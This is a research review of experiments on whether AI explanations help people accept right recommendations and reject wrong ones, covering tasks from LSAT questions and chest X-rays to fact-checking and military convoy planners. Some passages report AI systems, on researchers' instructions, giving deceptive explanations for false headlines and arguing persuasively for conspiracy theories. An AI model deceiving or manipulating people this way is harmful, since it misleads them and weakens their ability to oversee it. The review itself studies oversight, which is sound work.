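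On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when highlighted words were added as an explanation. Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy in the other two tasks either. But on beer reviews and the LSAT, people who saw an explanation accepted more of the AI's recommendations, both right and wrong, than people who saw only the recommendation and confidence. They therefore did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the overall figures.

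Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers, but only when the AI was less confident than usual. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. This is partly because the AI was right about 18 of the 25 reviews on which it was less confident, so anyone who became more doubtful about all of them would mostly be doubting right answers. Replacing the AI's highlights with phrases chosen by a person didn't help significantly either, which makes it less likely that poor highlighting was the problem.

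The exception was book reviews, where the highlighted words improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes in this task were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less after seeing a few obvious mistakes. They proposed this after seeing the results, but it fits the finding that participants who judged book reviews were the most likely to say they had ignored the AI.

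### Pooling the experiments

Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments into one estimate. They usually express each result as a standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.1 means a gap of one percentage point.

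*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covers 11 comparisons between recommendations with and without explanations, with 999 observations in total. Accuracy averaged 0.07 standard deviations higher with explanations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.30, so there was no clear evidence of a benefit. The expected range for the true effect in a new experiment was much wider, from −0.59 to 0.74, so a designer couldn't have used these results to predict whether a particular explanation would help or harm.

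Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, made the same comparison with far more participants (7,706). The average benefit was 0.09, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. Haag also rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The benefit was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk and a nonsignificant 0.05 in those with the lowest. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. Explained recommendations improved accuracy by 0.52 over no AI, so nearly all of that improvement seems to come from the recommendation itself.

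Both meta-analyses measured only overall accuracy, so an average effect near zero could mean that people ignored the explanations, or that they accepted more of both the right and the wrong recommendations and the effects roughly cancelled out. Haag included only three kinds of explanation: the contributions of individual details to the recommendation, similar examples, and counterfactuals, which describe what would have to change for the AI to recommend something else. The benefit didn't differ significantly between them. A sentence that a language model writes to justify its answer doesn't clearly belong to any of the three.

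In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared people working with an AI to whichever of the two did better alone, a higher standard than comparing them to people alone. Across 370 results from 106 experiments, the combination did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.64) but worse than the better of the two (an effect size of 0.23). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference, and they suggest that researchers may want to give explanations less attention.

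Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered far more. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. On pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, an operator's ability to catch errors depends mostly on what they already know, and an explanation has to add to that knowledge to be useful.

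For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. The improvement over people working alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = .002). This doesn't contradict Haag, because the comparison is with people who had no AI. Experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways, such as using better AI systems or different tasks. Explanations could also produce a larger improvement just by making people accept more recommendations from a strong AI. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI's own score, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone, by 0.35.

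Feedback may help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzes the data from the 106 experiments. In the few studies where people were told how their decisions had turned out, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone, especially when the AI also gave explanations. With so few studies this is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the book reviews, where people found out immediately when the AI was wrong.

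### Counting right and wrong recommendations separately

More recent experiments report separately how people respond to right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying used cars to judge whether the prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the correct answers. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, gave a recommendation based on the photographs and the technical details, which was right in 75% of cases. Half the participants also saw short written explanations.

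With explanations, people accepted 74.6% of right recommendations instead of 69.9%, and rejected 37.7% of wrong ones instead of 40.0%. Only the first difference is statistically significant. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, but Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that people got better at telling right from wrong advice, because the effect of explanations on acceptance didn't differ significantly between the two. Calculated from the group averages, d′, which measures how well people told right from wrong advice, went from about 0.27 to 0.35, and c, which measures their bias toward accepting it, went from about 0.39 to 0.49.

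People were poor at choosing which recommendations to reject. Across all conditions, they rejected 30.5% of recommendations, and only about a third of those rejections were justified. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time, so a quarter of random rejections would have been justified. Accepting every recommendation would have made people right 75% of the time, while even the most accurate group was right only 66.9% of the time on average.

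Mishra and colleagues also showed half the participants what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. They had chosen the cars so that the AI's recommendation was right 75% of the time whether or not these two verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the recommendation was right. Participants still treated it as confirmation. Showing verdicts that agreed raised acceptance of right recommendations from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered rejection of wrong ones from 37.5% to 25.0%. Showing conflicting verdicts had almost no effect.

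In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which the AI contradicted an answer people had already given. They asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, using information such as grades and unpaid fees. People answered first, then saw the AI's prediction, which was right for 11 of the 15 students, and gave a final answer. Some saw no explanation. The others saw how much each detail had contributed to the prediction, shown as highlighting in the table, as a bar chart or as text.

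When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. These figures include people who saw no explanation, so they show how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's in general. The effect of text explanations depended on whether people had used AI before. With text explanations, people who had never used AI switched 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so they were almost as likely to give up a right answer as a wrong one. People who had used AI before switched 51.1% of the time when it was right and 36.9% when it was wrong.

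Spillner and colleagues present this split as exploratory. The groups that saw text and bar charts also took part in a second round, with a different AI from the one used for the groups that saw highlighting or no explanation, so the groups differed in more than the explanations they saw. But the text contained the same information as the highlighting, which had no significant effect on switching. The wording of the text, or the extra time it took to read, may have persuaded people.

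Many people hardly read the explanations. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of people missed it. This was the easiest case, and everyone who was shown the instruction had already chosen the answer the AI then recommended. In general, people spent about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. An explanation is unlikely to expose an error when the person has made the same mistake as the AI, because they have no reason to read it closely.

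### Opposite results for puzzles and logic questions

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students. In the first, 27 students solved up to 16 visual puzzles, each a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing, which they had to choose from eight options. They answered each puzzle alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a text written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that mattered most to DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles.

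After reading the AI's explanation, people were more confident in their answers but not more accurate. Their accuracy was 37.0% at first, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they read the explanation. Their confidence at those three points, on a five-point scale, was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81. When the AI was wrong, people were right 33.7% of the time both before and after reading the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, which is not a significant change. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, and people had already decided whether to follow the AI before they saw its explanation. An explanation shown together with the recommendation may affect them more.

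In the second experiment, 100 students in five groups of 20 each solved ten puzzles. The AI was right on six of them. Students who worked alone were right 24.6% of the time. Accuracy was 53.5% with only the AI's answer, 55.0% with a heatmap and 57.0% with a written explanation. It was highest, at 60.5%, among students who saw the probability DCNet gave to each of the eight options. In the third experiment, 80 other students answered ten LSAT questions with recommendations from ChatGPT-5, of which six were again right.

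| Task and display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, recommendation only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
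| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people corrected fewer than half as many errors with explanations as with probabilities, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each group saw only four wrong recommendations, so 20 people made 80 decisions about them and corrected 13 with explanations and 30 with probabilities. The groups also saw different AI systems, since Claude wrote the explanations and DCNet supplied the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues chose each group's puzzles separately to get six right answers and four wrong ones from each system, so one group's errors may have been easier to correct. The probabilities may also have helped by showing the AI's second choice, which was an obvious place to look when people had to pick the right answer from the seven remaining options.

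Which display is better also depends on how often the AI is right. Let p be the share of right recommendations. If people kept accepting and correcting recommendations at the rates in the table, the two displays would give equal accuracy when

84.2p + 16.2(1 − p) = 75.8p + 37.5(1 − p)

which makes p about 0.72. With an AI that was right more than about 72% of the time, explanations would give higher accuracy, even though people would still correct far fewer errors with them. At 90%, for example, accuracy would be about 77% with explanations and 72% with probabilities. Both are well below what people would get by accepting everything. The real rates would probably change with a better AI, but the calculation shows that the six-to-four mixture favoured the probabilities.

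Cohen and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the system had automatically accepted DCNet's answer whenever its first choice was more than ten percentage points ahead of its second, and left the other puzzles to the person. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, higher than in any group. The calculation reused the answers of people who had seen the probabilities, so it wasn't a separate test. The improvement came entirely from accepting more of DCNet's right answers, 95.0% instead of 75.8%. Slightly fewer of its errors would have been corrected, 31.2% instead of 37.5%.

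On the LSAT, the language model's explanations had the best results on every measure. People accepted more right recommendations and corrected more wrong ones, and their accuracy of 72.5% was well above the AI's 60%. Among these experiments, this is the clearest case of explanations helping people tell right recommendations from wrong ones, but the result rests on four wrong recommendations and 20 people in each group. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and error recovery, which is probably a mistake, so the strength of the evidence for better error recovery is unclear.

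The probabilities were much less useful here. ChatGPT-5's came from prompting it for its confidence in each option, and they were often very high for wrong answers. DCNet's came from its internal scores and were usually more spread out. The comparison between explanations and probabilities therefore partly reflects how informative each model's probabilities were.

Cohen and colleagues write in their abstract that explanations of the puzzles "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from errors, and that trust and confidence are poor guides to performance. Their results support weaker claims than these. In both experiments that compared groups, the display with the highest accuracy also had the highest ratings for trust, clarity and understanding. In their revised discussion, which is more cautious, they note that the differences in error recovery on the puzzles were not significant,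 and conclude that no form of support was consistently best. They don't attribute the opposite results to any one cause, because the tasks, AI systems, explanations and probabilities all differed.

### What the mixed results have in common

In most of these experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation but did little to help them choose which ones to accept. Whether that raised accuracy depended largely on how often the AI was right, and the accuracy the AI needed for explanations to help varied widely. On the puzzles, explanations led to better decisions than probabilities did only if the AI was right more than about 72% of the time. With the used cars, explanations would have improved on the recommendation alone if the AI was right more than a third of the time, taking the small drop in justified rejections at face value.

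The exceptions are the book reviews and the second LSAT experiment, where people with explanations did better on wrong recommendations too. With the book reviews, people could easily see the right answer for themselves. In the LSAT experiment, the explanations may have made the right answer easier to find. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on each of the four options, summarizing the option and how it related to the question, and showed people the unedited text. Someone who doubted the recommended answer could compare it with the others without working out each one from scratch.

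Bansal and colleagues had used questions from the same test and found the opposite when they showed people an argument for only the recommended answer. Adding an argument for the AI's second choice didn't improve accuracy significantly, so the number of options covered can't fully account for the difference. The kind of text may also matter. Bansal's researchers wrote a supporting argument for every wrong option, which made each one sound better than it was, whereas ChatGPT-5 was only supposed to describe how each option related to the question. Cohen and colleagues reused Bansal's texts as their expert explanations, and people corrected fewer errors with them than with ChatGPT-5's. But the two experiments also used different AI systems, questions and participants, so it's still a guess that the kind of text made a difference.

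The used-car study fits the same idea. Mishra and colleagues suggest that their explanations described how the AI had reached its verdict but gave people no new evidence about the car. To check a claim that the price suited the mileage, a buyer still had to know what such cars usually cost. Researchers have used mazes to test directly whether explanations help more when they make the answer easier to check. A one-sentence rationale usually defends only the recommended answer, so it is more like the arguments in Bansal's LSAT experiment than the notes on all four options in Cohen's.

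## What happens when a plausible reason supports a wrong suggestion?

A recommendation can be right while the reason given for it is wrong, and the other way round. In the hypothetical hotel-review case, the AI recommends "Remove as fake" because the review mentions no detail of the stay. The recommendation and the reason can each be true or false, which gives four combinations. The names in the table come from Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*

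| | The reason is true | The reason is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** (the review is fake) | Convincing: the review has no details, and the moderator removes it. | Confusing: the review describes the breakfast at length. The moderator sees that the reason is false and may keep a fake review. |
| **Recommendation is wrong** (the review is genuine) | Misleading: a real guest wrote two vague lines. The moderator finds no details and removes a genuine review. | Revealing: a real guest described the broken shower in room 214. The moderator sees the mistake and keeps the review. |

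If an operator notices that a reason is false, she has grounds to doubt the recommendation. Her doubt is justified in the revealing case, where the recommendation is wrong, but not in the confusing case, where it is right. A true reason makes her more confident, which is a problem only when the recommendation is wrong. This misleading case is the hardest to guard against, because checking the reason makes her more likely to accept the error. The moderator read the review, found that the sentence about it was true, and became more certain of a wrong answer.

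An explanation can therefore help people catch errors only if it looks different to them when the recommendation is wrong. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and the moderator rejects a recommendation whenever its explanation seems off. If half of all explanations seem off to her, whether the AI is right or wrong, she rejects 10 wrong recommendations and 40 right ones, which is no better than rejecting half of them at random. If half the explanations for wrong recommendations seem off but only 5% of those for right ones do, she rejects 10 wrong recommendations and 4 right ones.

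Researchers mean different things by a correct explanation. Kayser and colleagues meant one that was medically correct, while in the bird experiment below it was one that fitted the species the AI had named. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the term for a faithful explanation, one that shows what determined the AI's decision. In that study, 200 people predicted a simulated AI's decisions from highlighted parts of a chart. They predicted less accurately when the highlighting overlapped by only 70% or 55% with the part that determined the decision, but the result at 85% was inconclusive.

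### Text and heatmaps on chest X-rays

Kayser and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays. The AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. For 20 images they saw only the suggestion, for 20 they also saw a heatmap of the regions that had influenced it most, for 20 a short text, and for 20 both. The AI was right 70% of the time in each set of 20.

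Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained. They generally scored explanations of wrong suggestions much lower than explanations of right ones, so experts could see a difference. The question was whether less expert readers could use it.

When the suggestion was wrong, people were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with a text explanation than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They were 10.1 points more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion when it came with a text from the better-rated half than when it came with no explanation. Text helped when the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, raising accuracy by 6.6 points compared with a heatmap. Both results follow from people agreeing with the AI more often when they saw text, 67.3% of the time compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays. People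 spent about seven seconds longer on each image with text than with no explanation, so they hadn't simply skipped it.

The quality of the heatmaps made more difference to people's decisions. A good heatmap for a wrong finding, or a poor one for a right finding, lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. Heatmap and text together worked best when their quality matched the suggestion's, raising accuracy 7.1 points above text alone. Some of the study's results were no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but the combination still gave a significant boost in the matched cases. This may be because a heatmap shows the reader where to look, which makes the text easier to check.

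A designer can't show only the matched explanations without knowing which suggestions are wrong. Across all the images, participants were about equally accurate with all four displays. They still ranked text first and heatmaps last, below having no explanation. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate.

### One-sentence reasons for naming birds

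Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested all four combinations. They asked 136 people, many of them birdwatchers, to name 12 birds from photographs, and used a quiz to class 83 of them as experts and 53 as non-experts. Participants named each bird alone and then again after seeing the AI's answer and an explanation. About half saw one-sentence explanations, and the others saw the three photographs the AI treated as most similar. Everyone saw three birds from each combination, so the AI was right half the time.

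The AI correctly identified a magnolia warbler and described its yellow belly, striped breast and grey head. It also correctly identified a cerulean warbler, but said it had a grey head, which the species doesn't have. It misidentified a third bird as a Bewick's wren, and accurately described that species as small and brown with a white eyebrow. It misidentified a fourth as a yellow-billed cuckoo, which is brown with a white belly, but described it as white with a black wing.

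The researchers checked each sentence against the species the AI had named, so a "correct" reason for a wrong name might not match the photograph. Anyone who looked closely could then have noticed the mistake. This experiment is therefore a weaker test of what happens when a plausible reason supports a wrong suggestion than the X-ray experiment.

Even so, non-experts almost always took the AI's answer. When they started out wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 89% of cases with a correct sentence and 86% with an incorrect one. When they started out right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 5% of cases with a correct sentence and never with an incorrect one. These last two figures rest on few cases because non-experts seldom started out right. Experts in that position kept their answer in 40% to 49% of cases, and whether the sentence was correct made no significant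 difference. Morrison and colleagues point out that the sentences were general enough to fit several species, which may be why a wrong one didn't stand out. How confidently the sentence was worded ("definitely" or "might be") made no significant difference either.

People responded more to the photographs. When the AI was wrong, experts whose own answer was right kept it in 57% of cases if most of the photographs showed a different species from the one the AI had named, but in only 29% if all three showed the named species. The matching photographs apparently made experts more likely to give up a right answer. Mismatched photographs also made people less likely to take good advice. Non-experts switched to the AI's right answer in 65% of cases when the photographs were mismatched, compared with 91% when they matched.

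Among the incorrect explanations in this experiment, 90% of those for right answers showed pictures of several different species, compared with 40% of those for wrong answers. Anyone who took the mix of species as a warning that the AI was unsure would have doubted it more often when it was right. To discover this about a cue, an operator has to find out afterwards which recommendations were wrong.

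Incorrect explanations may also hurt people's performance after they stop using the AI. Baer and colleagues describe a later experiment by Spitzer, Holstein and Morrison (2025) in which people identified architectural styles with the help of text explanations. Incorrect explanations made them worse at the task both while they worked with the AI and when they later worked without it.

### Fact-checking with convincing errors

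Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared showing people an explanation with showing them the evidence behind it. Each of 80 online workers judged 20 claims as true or false, and half of the claims were true. The claims came from a game in which players write statements meant to fool other players. ChatGPT received ten Wikipedia paragraphs with each claim and answered correctly 78% of the time. The workers formed five groups of 16, and the table shows how often each group was right when ChatGPT's explanation reached the right answer and when it did not.

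| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were almost as accurate with the paragraphs (73%) as with the explanation (74%), and the explanation cut the time per claim from 2.5 minutes to 1.0. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than those who saw only the claim. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic.

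When people caught an error using the explanation alone, the most common reason (41%) was that the explanation contradicted itself. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, but its explanation gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as the Bronx.

For the two-sided display, Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the claim was true and, separately, why it was false. People saw both explanations but no verdict. They were right more often on claims that the ordinary explanation got wrong (56% instead of 35%) and less often on claims it got right (73% instead of 87%). If we count an answer opposite to the ordinary explanation's as a rejection, sensitivity (d′) is about 0.74 with one side and 0.76 with both, while reluctance to reject (c) falls from 0.76 to 0.23. The second argument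 made people more willing to depart from ChatGPT's answer, but not noticeably better at choosing when to do so.

At those rates, the one-sided explanation leads to more correct answers whenever the AI is right more than 60% of the time. The two-sided version would suit an operator whose main job is to catch errors. The two-sided version failed when ChatGPT argued well for the wrong side, sometimes by inventing a fact. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. ChatGPT argued against the claim by correctly stating that he ranked fifth and for it by repeating that he ranked third, so someone who didn't already know his rank had no way to choose between the two arguments.

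These groups were small, and the model, GPT-3.5, is now very old. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used an even older model, GPT-3, but a much larger sample of 1,192 people. Each participant rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict, and could then change the rating. About half the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some people saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and others also saw a reason.

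A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Most of the harm therefore came from the verdict, but the reason made it considerably worse. (One of the trivia examples in the paper has its labels reversed. It treats the statement that a plane's black box is black as true, although flight recorders are bright orange. The results here concern only the headlines.)

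Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They hadn't preregistered this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect how far people's ratings could move. Someone who already doubts a false headline, for example, has little room to change their rating when the AI agrees that it is false. The researchers also chose relevant, coherent explanations, so the experiment shows the effect of well-made false reasons rather than how persuasive an average mistake is.

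People who scored higher on a test of resisting a tempting first answer weren't significantly less affected by the wrong verdicts, with or without reasons. People who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines slightly more when a deceptive explanation came with them. People believed false headlines less when the explanation's logic was bad, meaning that the reason, even if true, wouldn't have shown that the headline was true. Bad logic made no significant difference for true headlines wrongly called false.

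Recent language models can also argue persuasively for falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory. Several leading models could substantially raise or lower average belief, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective than arguing for it. People who had heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and trusted AI more. However, arguing against a conspiracy produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections undid the effect of arguing for one. Participants had whole conversations with a model instructed to persuade them, so the results are weak evidence of how often an ordinary recommendation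 misleads. But they suggest that better models won't necessarily make false reasons easier to recognise.

### Why a reason raises confidence

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed psychology experiments on a related effect, in which people who had to explain or imagine a possibility became more confident that it was true. Koehler argued that to explain something, people temporarily assume it is true and then ask how well it would account for the evidence. If so, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should have the same effect.

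People in those experiments produced the explanations themselves, whereas an operator reads one that the AI provides. Tešić and Hahn cite Koehler's review and later work as evidence that providing an explanation for something also raises confidence in it. Reading "fake, because it mentions no detail" could plausibly lead a moderator to imagine that the review is fake and check whether the lack of detail fits.

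A plausible reason will probably fit the recommendation even when the recommendation is wrong. Suppose an AI labels a review fake because it gives no details of the stay, and such details are missing from 70% of fake reviews and 50% of genuine ones. The missing details fit the label, but they are only 1.4 times as likely in a fake review as in a genuine one. If the review was equally likely to be fake or genuine beforehand, they raise the chance that it is fake to only 58%. A moderator who considers how well the evidence fits the recommendation, but not how well it fits the alternative, will be much more confident than that.

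This account would explain how a true reason can mislead, and why people who saw arguments for both sides departed from ChatGPT's answer more often. But none of the experiments with AI recommendations above directly tested whether people temporarily assume that the recommendation is right. People may also just take being given a reason as a sign that the AI is competent, since even an empty reason can sometimes persuade.

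### Suspicion aimed at the wrong cases

An explanation can also make people more suspicious without helping them find the errors. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024), people judged someone's occupation from a short biography with the help of an AI. The explanation highlighted words in the biography that were relevant to the job, such as "research" or "schools", for some people, and words related to gender, such as "he" or "she", for others.

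According to Gallaga's summary of *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people chose between "teacher" and "professor" with an AI's recommendation. They were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gendered words. People who saw these words highlighted suspected gender bias, but their overrides were no more accurate than those of people who saw the relevant words highlighted.

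It was reasonable to be suspicious of a system that decides whether someone is a professor partly from the word "she". But pronouns appear in most biographies, so highlighting "she" does little to show which predictions are wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues found that how often people followed the AI's recommendations was related to how fair they thought it was, and that the explanations didn't help them tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

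### When the explanation contradicts itself

Contradictions are more useful because they concern the specific answer the operator is judging. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in 9 of them. Those who caught errors had often noticed a contradiction or checked a source.

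The researchers then ran a controlled experiment in which 308 people each answered eight two-choice questions with the help of prepared AI responses. The AI's answer was right for four of the questions. Each response gave the answer alone or with an explanation, links to three sources, or both. GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The last two columns of the table are rough estimates from the group averages.

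| Response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

Without an explanation or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, which is why d′ is negative. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a test group could answer, so the wrong answer often seemed more natural. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, as in the older studies by Si and by Bansal. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

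Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the AI was wrong and sources were available, people were right 37.0% of the time if they opened one and 24.2% if they didn't. People chose whether to click, so some of this gap may reflect who clicked and on which questions. The sources were real and mostly accurate, and an AI that cited bad ones would presumably help less.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction. People accepted wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when it contradicted itself.

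That is a clear improvement, but people still accepted about 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained contradictions. They accepted about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation, averaged over responses with and without sources, so the contradictions mostly removed the persuasion that an explanation had added. The study didn't control which explanations contained contradictions, so the three questions where they appeared may have differed from the others in other ways, such as how easily people could work out the answer.

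A contradiction is a good warning sign because it appeared only with wrong answers, but it appeared with only a quarter of them. The real share could be higher or lower, because Kim and colleagues told GPT-4o which answer to defend. If an AI is right 80% of the time and its explanations follow the same pattern, 5 of its 20 errors in 100 answers will come with a contradiction, and an operator who reads carefully can catch those five. Of the other 95 answers, 15 are still wrong, so finding no contradiction lowers the chance of an error only from 20% to about 16%.

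## What happens when operators supervise automated planners?

Military researchers have tested explanations on people who supervise automated planners, programs that suggest a route for a convoy or choose which drone to send on a mission. Unlike someone judging a trivia question, these operators usually have a map, reports from headquarters, and training in how to read both. In one experiment, people accepted far fewer wrong suggestions when they were shown a short reason. In most of the others, explanations mainly helped people accept correct suggestions.

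### Three levels of transparency

Much of this research uses the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It builds on the engineer Mica Endsley's earlier account of situation awareness, which divides it into noticing what is around you, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. SAT lists what a planner's display should show to support each of these. The examples here are invented.

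- Level 1 is what the planner intends: "Take the eastern road."
- Level 2 is why: "There may be a bomb on the main road."
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is: "The detour should add ten minutes, but nobody has checked the eastern road since this morning."

The levels add up, so a Level 3 display normally includes the other two. A one-sentence rationale is mostly Level 2.

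The model sorts information by its subject, not by whether it would expose a mistake, so a display could cover all three levels and still look the same whether the planner is right or wrong. Experimenters also compare different levels. Some add a reason to a bare recommendation, while others add projections to a display that already gives reasons, so "more transparency helped" can refer to different changes.

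### The convoy experiments

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, ran two experiments in which each person completed three missions, guiding three simulated military vehicles through a town. In each mission, a program called RoboLeader suggested leaving the planned route six times, and four of those suggestions were right.

Icons on a map marked possible hazards, such as a roadblock or a sniper. Messages from a commander then confirmed a hazard or reported that it had cleared. People could work out the right route from the icons and messages without RoboLeader. But they also had to watch camera feeds for enemies, answer questions about their surroundings, and ignore messages meant for other units. A new message arrived about every 30 seconds.

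Each experiment had 60 participants, mostly students, in three groups of 20. They trained for about an hour and a half and had to score 90% on a test before starting. The groups differed only in the notices they saw from RoboLeader. *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016) gives the wording. The first group saw only "Change to convoy path recommended". The second group also saw the hazard and a reason, such as "Reroute to avoid Potential IED" (an improvised bomb). The third group saw all of this plus the age of the report in hours, such as "TOR: 1" (TOR stands for "time of report").

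The table shows the average number of mistakes per person. The values of d′ (sensitivity) and c (the criterion for rejecting a suggestion) are rough estimates from the group averages.

| Notice | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, bare | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.37 | 0.79 |
| First experiment, with reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 2.21 | 0.23 |
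| First experiment, with reason and time | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.68 | 0.69 |
| Second experiment, bare | 1.00 | 3.75 | 1.46 | −0.24 |
| Second experiment, with reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 1.51 | −0.28 |
| Second experiment, with reason and time | 1.50 | 3.10 | 1.32 | −0.01 |

In the first experiment, people who saw the bare notice accepted 54% of wrong suggestions, while those who saw the reason accepted 19%. Both groups rejected about the same number of right suggestions, so the reason did not simply make people more suspicious of everything. Nine of the 20 people who saw the reason accepted no wrong suggestions, compared with two of the 20 who saw the bare notice. Six people in the bare-notice group accepted all six wrong suggestions.

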